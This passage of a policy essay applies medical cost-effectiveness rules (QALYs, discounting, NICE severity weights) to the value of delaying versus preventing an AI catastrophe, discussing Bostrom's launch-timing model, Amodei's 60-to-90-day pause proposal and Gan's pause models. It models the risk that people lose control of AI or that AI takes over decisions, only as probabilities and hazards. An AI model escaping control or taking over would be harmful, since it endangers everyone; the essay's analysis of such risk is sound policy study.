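The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brings a life expectancy of *L*<sub>1</sub> years, a pure delay adds life-years when:

*p* > 1 − 40/*L*<sub>1</sub>

If *L*<sub>1</sub> is 60, the break-even risk falls to about 33%. If success doesn't extend life at all, a delay helps at any risk above zero, and a one-year delay is again worth about 1/40 as much as prevention. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about whether a pure delay is good or bad, because they expect medicine to extend life by different amounts.

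*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast an AI lab should advance. Unlike Bostrom's basic model, it includes the risk from the lab's existing systems during a pause. If computing power does not grow and the lab learns nothing while it waits, a pause only exposes people to that risk for longer.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds several assumptions from health economics. Discounting at 3% a year reduces the 1,400 years to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the potential gain is no longer many times what people already have. The break-even risk for a pure delay falls from 97% to 44%.

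This also weakens the complaint that 1,400 years is an arbitrary figure, which Bostrom partly concedes. Once he discounts the future, even an endless life would raise the break-even risk only from 44% to 45%.

Next he gives life after a successful launch twice the quality weight of life today, which raises the break-even risk to 72%. Finally, he assumes diminishing marginal utility, arguing that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses the power function with a *g* of 0.26, a mid-range value from the surveys of how people value future years.

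The table shows Bostrom's recommended waits for a starting risk of 50%. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it:

| Yearly fall in risk | Plain life-years | 3% discounting | Life twice as good after success | *g* of 0.26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
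| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the assumptions barely affect the answer. When it improves slowly or not at all, they decide it.

The better life would be after a successful launch, the stronger the case for launching earlier, but only up to a point. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 5% a year and the discount rate is 3%, waiting is better than launching at once when the risk is above 52%, even if success would be infinitely good.

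The "launch now" at the top of the last column appears to be a mistake. With no safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 20 months. The formula counts future years from today, so people get no future years if a launch today fails. The curve is extremely steep near zero, which makes the first months of extra life so valuable that a short enough pure delay helps at any risk above zero.

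This affects the value of delay only slightly. At a 20% risk, the best pure delay is about three days. As with the cancer patient, the effect would mostly disappear if the curve covered people's whole lives.

### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom thinks safety will improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and then very little.

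In this version of the model, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests, and a system with a 30% risk fails them 30% of the time. Launching sooner after a pass and later after a failure works better than fixing a date in advance.

However, the benefit of a late pause is an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which computing power keeps growing, and a 12-month pause lowers total risk if it begins at the start but raises it if it begins after about 13 months. The models differ too much for this to refute Bostrom, but it shows that the best time to pause depends on how each model represents the danger. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries,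 or unused computing power might build up and make progress explosive when the pause ends.

Other medical progress would make waiting less risky. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since waiting that long would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

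A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify slower AI development, but he gave no probabilities. This is a serious gap, because delay is very harmful only if people have no other way to live much longer.

### Priority for people with the least life

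The best launch date differs from person to person. An 80-year-old in poor health may not survive a nine-year wait, while a healthy child almost certainly will. People who are ill or miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarianism, the view that the worst-off should get extra weight, would usually favour an earlier launch.

Whether the old or the young get priority depends on what makes someone badly off. The old get priority if it is having few years left, much as dying patients did under NICE's end-of-life rule, and the young get priority if it is having lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the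 stronger claim just because he has lived less time.

He prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries this would still favour older people on the whole, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and so longer lives. In poor countries, where many children die, he isn't sure which age group it would favour.

Bostrom distinguishes this priority from diminishing marginal utility. A poor person may benefit more from $100 than a rich person, and may have a stronger claim to it even if both would benefit equally. Similarly, an extra year may be worth more to someone with a short life, and that person may also deserve priority.

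One view that would favour much longer waits is that a full life takes about seventy years and further years add little. Bostrom compares such a life to a cup that can hold only so much. If he accepted this view, centuries of extra life would lose most of their value, and a failed launch would mainly hurt the young, who haven't had their seventy years.

Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they associate old age with illness, loneliness and pain. If superintelligence restored youthful health, and friends and family also lived on, there would be no obvious reason for life to lose its value at seventy. Even now, many old people want to keep living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

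That study is good evidence against a limit of seventy years, but weaker evidence for the value of a thousandth year of life, which nobody has experienced.

The full-cup view resembles the "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the health economist Alan Williams in 1997. But the fair-innings argument is about fairness between people. Someone who dies at 30 misses out on a normal share of life, so under this argument a health service should give 30-year-olds priority over people who have already had that share. Bostrom points out that the fair share would presumably grow if it became normal to live to 500.

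Bostrom's argument against the "full cup" view of life doesn't settle the fair innings question. Someone can believe that a healthy 80-year-old would gain a great deal from another century and still think it unfair to risk a child's first seventy years to provide it.

### Whose decision it is

Many critics object to the person-affecting view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, thinks that choosing this view decides the answer in advance. If only living people's welfare counts, and only AI can offer them something close to immortality, of course they should gamble almost everything on AI. He adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked extinction for tiny chances of immortality.

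Bostrom replied that he treats the person-affecting view as only one component of a more complicated ethical position. He wants to study that component separately, and he has written other papers that give great weight to future generations. Studying one component at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the paper can't establish when anyone should launch superintelligence, and he says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

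Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doesn't accept this defence. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Haggstrom also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes this omission stand out, because a heart patient can refuse her operation but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom says, correctly, that his analysis can inform a decision whoever makes it, but the patient's consent is much of what makes a dangerous operation acceptable.

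### Killing some people to extend other lives

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader objected with an example in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. People would then have 42 years left on average, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so launching would be the better choice under the simplest model.

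Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live longer. Yet the model gives this the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies, which anyone who cares even a little about humanity's survival should consider worse. The comparison also applies to more moderate cases, such as the worked example, where launching after 8.8 years is equivalent to killing about a third of people so that the rest can live longer.

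Bostrom answered that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not which choice is acceptable. He also thinks killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same, and that some people object to the unequal outcomes. The difference between killing and allowing is real, but it doesn't help much here, because launching a system with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is also something people do to others.

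### Putting off the launch forever

The same reader worried that the launch would never happen. If people today should wait three years under the model, then so should next year's population, which will also have 40 years left on average.

In the basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk falls while people wait. After the first year of the 8.8-year wait, the risk is 47.5%, and a new calculation gives a wait of 7.8 years.

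The reader is right if marginal utility diminishes. At a constant 50% risk, the formula then gives an optimal delay of about 20 months. When those months are over, people who again count only the years ahead of them will get the same answer, as they will after every further delay.

Bostrom considers a similar possibility, that people may keep postponing a launch as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers might also always be healthy people with decades ahead of them, who have good reason to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent an endless delay, but he is less confident of this if one developer or an international body controls the timing.

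### The wish that humanity continue

Existing people care about more than their own lifespans. The researcher Jan Kulveit points out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A calculation that counts only QALYs leaves out these wishes, even though they belong to people alive today.

Bostrom thinks that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out. Old people may want superintelligence launched later for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want it launched earlier for their parents and grandparents. He sets aside the wish for humanity to survive, which he thinks belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. But hardly anyone wants humanity to end, so it's hard to see what would cancel out that wish.

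People on the forum disagreed about how strong the wish is. Habryka cited nuclear waste plans that extend hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens. Another reader mentioned falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. None of this measures how much of their own lives people would give up for humanity's future.

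A small sacrifice for future generations can change the result. One reader re-ran Bostrom's basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. People waited at least four years in all the scenarios the reader tested. Where safety doesn't improve, though, the sacrifice doesn't reduce the risk that a launch ends humanity.

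## The medical rules applied to a delay of AI catastrophe

In the first worked example, 8.2 billion people each had 40 years left to live, there was a 10% chance that AI would kill them all very soon, and a one-year pure delay was worth 2.5% (1/40) as much as prevention. Most of the medical rules would give a different figure. The comparison excludes for now the benefits that AI might bring, which can make a pure delay harmful, as in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery.

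### One year of delay under each rule

The 10% risk cancels out of every calculation, so it is enough to compare what one person gains in the case where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. A delay gives her one year in full health and prevention gives her 40.

| Rule | Value of a one-year delay | Value of prevention | Relative credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
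| Discounted at 3.5% | 1 | 22.1 | 4.5% |
| Discounted at 1.5% | 1 | 30.4 | 3.3% |
| Weight of 1.7 for the delay only | 1.7 | 40 | 4.25% |
| Weight of 1.7 for both | 1.7 | 68 | 2.5% |
| Weight of 1.7 for the first four months of any gain | 1.23 | 40.23 | 3.1% |
| NICE's weights for very rare diseases | 1 | 120 | 0.8% |
| Fixed bonus from Shah and colleagues' survey | 1.15 | 40.15 | 2.9% |
| Fixed bonus from Rowen and colleagues' survey | 4.3 | 43.3 | 9.9% |
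| Diminishing marginal utility, with *g* at 0.26 | 1 | 15.3 | 6.5% |

The delay's single year counts in full, as 1 QALY, at either discount rate. At 3.5%, forty healthy years are worth 22.1 QALYs, so the delay is worth 1/22.1, or 4.5%, as much. (Discounting continuously instead of year by year gives 4.6%.) At 1.5%, the forty years are worth 30.4 QALYs, and the delay is worth 3.3% as much.

A weight of 1.7 leaves the credit at 2.5% (1.7/68), because delay and prevention benefit the same people and the weight therefore applies to both. Applying it only to the delay would raise the credit to 4.25%. Using equal-value life-years also leaves the credit at 2.5%, because every year in the example has the same quality.

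If the weight covers only the first four months of any gain, each option gets an extra 0.7 × 4/12, or 0.23 years. The fixed bonuses also add the same amount to both. The 9.9% comes from the larger of two survey estimates that differ by a factor of about 20, so it should count for little.

The rare-disease weights lower the credit, because they give a gain of 40 QALYs a weight of 3 and a gain of one QALY a weight of 1.

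With diminishing marginal utility, the value of *T* more years is proportional to *T*<sup>0.74</sup>. If one year is worth 1, 40 years are worth 40<sup>0.74</sup>, or 15.3, so the credit is 6.5%. With a *g* of 0.35, the figure from the Spanish surveys, the credit would be 9.1%. But if the curve covers people's whole lives and not just the years ahead, the credit is only 2.8% for a typical 33-year-old with 40 years left. An analyst who accepts the 6.5% shouldn't discount as well, since the curve may already include impatience.

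Real populations include people of every age, which raises the higher figures slightly. If people's remaining lifespans are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the credit is 5.1% with 3.5% discounting, and 6.8% with the curve.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Nobody in government is proposing a one-year delay on its own. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more concrete proposal in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

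Suppose that the wait postpones the catastrophe by exactly its own length and changes nothing else. The unweighted credit is then:

- for 60 days, (60/365.25) / 40 = 0.41%
- for 90 days, (90/365.25) / 40 = 0.62%

At a 10% risk, that is a gain of 135 to 202 million life-years. Cutting the risk from 10% to about 9.95% would do as much good.

The resulting delay may be shorter than the wait, though, because companies would keep working with their older models, or longer, because they would have to wait again after each big improvement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates that a 60-to-90-day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middles of wide ranges, and they generously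 assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the catastrophe were delayed by 3.5 to 5 months, the credit would be 0.7% to 1.0%.

Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, which is worth about 0.1% at face value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The value of a postponement depends on how long it delays the catastrophe, and postponing one training run by six weeks may hardly delay it.

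Anthropic used the six weeks to move staff to security and to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times. None of that work counts in a calculation of pure delay. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the aim of slowing down is to give risk prevention time to keep up. So the 0.41% to 0.62% is what his proposal would be worth if it only delayed catastrophe and did not improve safety at all.

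### When everyone is the patient

The medical rules may not suit this problem. NICE uses severity weights to decide who comes first when it can't pay for everybody. Extinction threatens everybody, so giving all of humanity a weight of 1.7 gives nobody priority over anyone else. This counts against the higher credit of 4.25%, which depends on the people helped by a delay being in more urgent need than those helped by prevention.

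The best reply is that some people are still worse off than others. Somebody with terminal cancer and less than a year to live gains as much from delaying the catastrophe by a year as from preventing it. A rule that favours people with little time left therefore gives delay more credit, but such people are too few to change the result much. If remaining lifespans are spread evenly from 0 to 80 years, and everyone with under two years left gets a weight of 1.7, the credit rises by about 0.03 percentage points.

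Severity weights can also vary within the population in a way that favours prevention. At a 60% risk of catastrophe, people with more than about 33 years left would expect to lose over 12 discounted QALYs, so they would get a weight of 1.2, while older people would get no extra weight. This shifts value towards the young, who have the most to gain from prevention, but only lowers the discounted credit from 5.1% to 5.0%.

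### A 10% risk is not a prognosis

NICE wrote its rules for patients who already have a disease and whose prospects doctors can estimate from trials and records. Someone who faces a 10% risk of an early death from AI still has a life expectancy of 36 years. She can expect 19.9 discounted QALYs instead of 22.1, a loss of 2.2 QALYs, or 10%, so her severity weight is 1.

The risk would have to reach about 54% for a weight of 1.2 and 81% for a weight of 1.7, and exceed 95% to meet the old end-of-life rule's limit of 24 months. Few forecasts are that high. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and a scenario from the AI Futures Project with a risk of 75%, which is high enough only for the 1.2 weight.

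A defender of the weights could reply that this misdescribes the risk. A health service waits for a diagnosis and treats the person who is ill, rather than averaging one dying patient with nine healthy people and concluding that the group is fairly well. With AI, the diagnosis may come too late, but if the catastrophe is coming, everyone is already like a patient with months to live.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't help the case for delay. Delay and prevention both get a weight of 1.7 if the reply succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the credit is 2.5% either way. The reply matters only under the rare-disease weights, where it works against delay. Preventing a 10% risk gains each person 4 QALYs on average, which is too little for any extra weight, so uncertainty raises the credit under those weights from 0.8% to 2.5%.

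Uncertainty also weakens the best argument for valuing a dying patient's last months more highly, which is that she needs time to prepare. Few people who put the risk at 10% would spend an extra year saying goodbye, and if everyone died, there would be nobody left to provide for. This lowers the credit for a delay towards the unweighted figure. A public, credible warning might change people's behaviour, but a warning that convincing would probably also change how governments treat the risk, so the delay would no longer be pure.

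Doctors usually know what a disease will do, but an AI catastrophe could take several forms. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish cases in which AI takes control of important decisions and people then die at once, die years later, or survive in a permanently worse world.

The credit for a delay is higher if extinction would come only after some years under AI, as in the April 2026 estimate. If it came after ten years, a one-year delay would be worth 1/30 of prevention, or 3.3%. The credit doesn't change if people would survive in a worse world. If AI would halve everybody's quality of life, a one-year delay would gain half a QALY and prevention would gain 20, so the ratio would still be 1/40.

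### What a delay displaces

When the NHS pays for a life-prolonging drug, other patients lose care. Delaying AI takes nothing from the NHS budget, but people lose AI services, medical advances that AI might have made, and possibly a lead over a less careful rival.

The medical method can be used to estimate how large these losses can be before they outweigh the time gained. At a 10% risk, a one-year pure delay gives each person a tenth of a year on average. At the top of NICE's standard range, £35,000 per QALY, that is worth £3,500 per person in Britain. A delay of 60 to 90 days is worth about £580 to £860 per person.

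*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates what customers lose if a company puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then resumes development. They lose about half of the value of the company's services over two years, but only 4.1% over five years, because the later services are worth far more. Gan doesn't convert these losses into health or compare them with the fall in risk, so they can't be subtracted from the £3,500.

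The lead over a rival is harder to value. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the second-placed country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because much of the follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader alone paused for a year, it would lose its whole lead.

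When the rival keeps racing, two domestic rules for slowing down reduce the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. One is a monthly cap on risk, and the other makes companies do their research with older models, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Both slow the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The older-models rule in *Risk Ceilings* uses a lag of 21 months, so 60 to 90 days might not raise the world's risk, but the result is a reason not to assume that a short wait leaves that risk unchanged.

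An agreement between the two countries would avoid this problem for a while. In Gan's example, both have good reason to maintain a pause for 18.9 months. After that, growing computing power would let a country that cheated catch up so fast that the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. If they also verified each other's safety research, the pause could last 25.5 months. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

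These losses lower the net value of delay and could make it negative. Their effect on the relative credit is less clear, because prevention also involves losses. If the only sure way to prevent a catastrophe is never to build advanced AI, prevention gives up every benefit that a delay only postpones. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity might accept that loss if the risk of extinction couldn't be brought to zero, unless there is no limit to how much better AI can make people's lives. But if safety research can remove the danger with few resources, prevention sacrifices little and delay looks worse by comparison.

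### Waiting for a safer method

Bostrom's heart patient might put off a dangerous operation in the hope that surgeons will find a safer one. Imatinib gave leukaemia patients a similar benefit if they lived until dasatinib became available. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. For AI, the better treatment would be safety research that makes a launch less dangerous, and the value of waiting depends mostly on how fast that research progresses.

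Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the risk of catastrophe over the 18 months between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at almost all mental work. The hazard at any moment is the chance per month that people lose control of AI, given that they haven't yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. At full speed, *H* is 1.386 and the probability is 75%.

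The reduction in cumulative hazard from a short pause, per month, is:

*m* × *A* − *w*

*m* is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces later hazards, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard from existing systems. At the start of the 18 months, *mA* − *w* is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. A one-month pause at that point lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

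The value of a pause falls as development continues, because the existing systems become more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead. After month 15.9, another month of pause raises the total hazard. This point comes at month 14.8 if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, and at month 16.7 if it moves the computing power from capability research to safety research. That move also more than doubles the value of an early month of pause, to 0.255.

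Nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes AI, so Gan worked backwards from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a strict system of safety checks could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and chose *m* to fit. The 0.117 therefore follows from that judgement and is not independent evidence for it. If research were half as productive, an early month would save about 0.057, and if it achieved nothing, the month would add 0.0024.

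This is also the main disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. If Lifland is right, waiting 60 to 90 days can remove only a small part of the risk.

The best time to pause also depends on how safety research progresses. Suppose safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later systems. The best 12-month pause then begins after 9.2 months and cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. This result gives some support to Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late, but following that advice would be a mistake in Gan's main scenario.

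How a company slows down matters even more than when. Gan compares several rules, each of which delays development by at most 12 months:

| Rule | Fall in the probability of catastrophe, from 75% |
| --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers | 58.6 points |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 54.8 points |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 points |
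| Using only older models for research | 6.8 points |

A rule that valued all these delays by their length would give them the same credit.

### Counting the risk reduction once

As in the first worked example, the gain from a risk-reducing delay has two parts, one from the lower risk and one from the extra time. If *s* is the share of the risk that the delay removes, and *c* is the credit for a pure delay of the same length, then:

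relative credit = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

The medical rules affect only *c*. When a year's delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, *s* is 0.1, and the unweighted credit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025, or about 12.3%. The table applies the formula to this delay and to two pauses from Gan's model, with the hazards scaled down so that the risk starts at 10%:

| Delay | Risk afterwards | Credit with years counted equally | Credit with *g* at 0.26 |
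| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year, no change in risk | 10% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| One year, small fall in risk | 9% | 12.3% | 15.9% |
| One month at the start, Gan's model | 9.2% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| 12 months at the start, Gan's model | 3.8% | 63% | 64% |

The choice of medical rule can more than double the credit for a pure delay, but it makes almost no difference for the 12-month pause in Gan's model, because nearly all of that pause's value comes from the assumed progress in safety.

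The easiest way to count that progress twice is to add the option value from medicine to a calculation that already uses the lower risk. When a year's delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, each person gains 0.01 × 40 years from the lower risk and 0.09 × 1 year from the added time, for a total of 0.49 years. The medical method starts with the pure delay, 0.1 × 1 year, and adds the chance that a fix arrives during the year, multiplied by the 39 years it would provide beyond the delay. This gives 0.1 + 0.01 × 39, which is also 0.49 years. Both methods are correct, but they describe the same benefit. Adding the option value of 0.39 to the first total would give 0.88 years and a credit of 22%.

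An analyst should therefore either lower the risk or add an option value, but not both. The 1.7 weight for short extensions needs similar care. Applying it to the whole 12.3% would give 20.8%, but most of that 12.3% consists of the same long lives that prevention would save. If only the extra time gets the weight, the credit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0425, or 13.8%.

Gan's 0.117 is also already net of the danger from existing systems, so subtracting that danger again would count it twice. But anyone who starts from a pure delay needs to include it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and computing power does not grow and researchers learn nothing during a month's pause at the start. On Gan's assumptions, existing systems would add about 0.016 percentage points to the risk, reducing the credit for the month from 0.21% to 0.05%.
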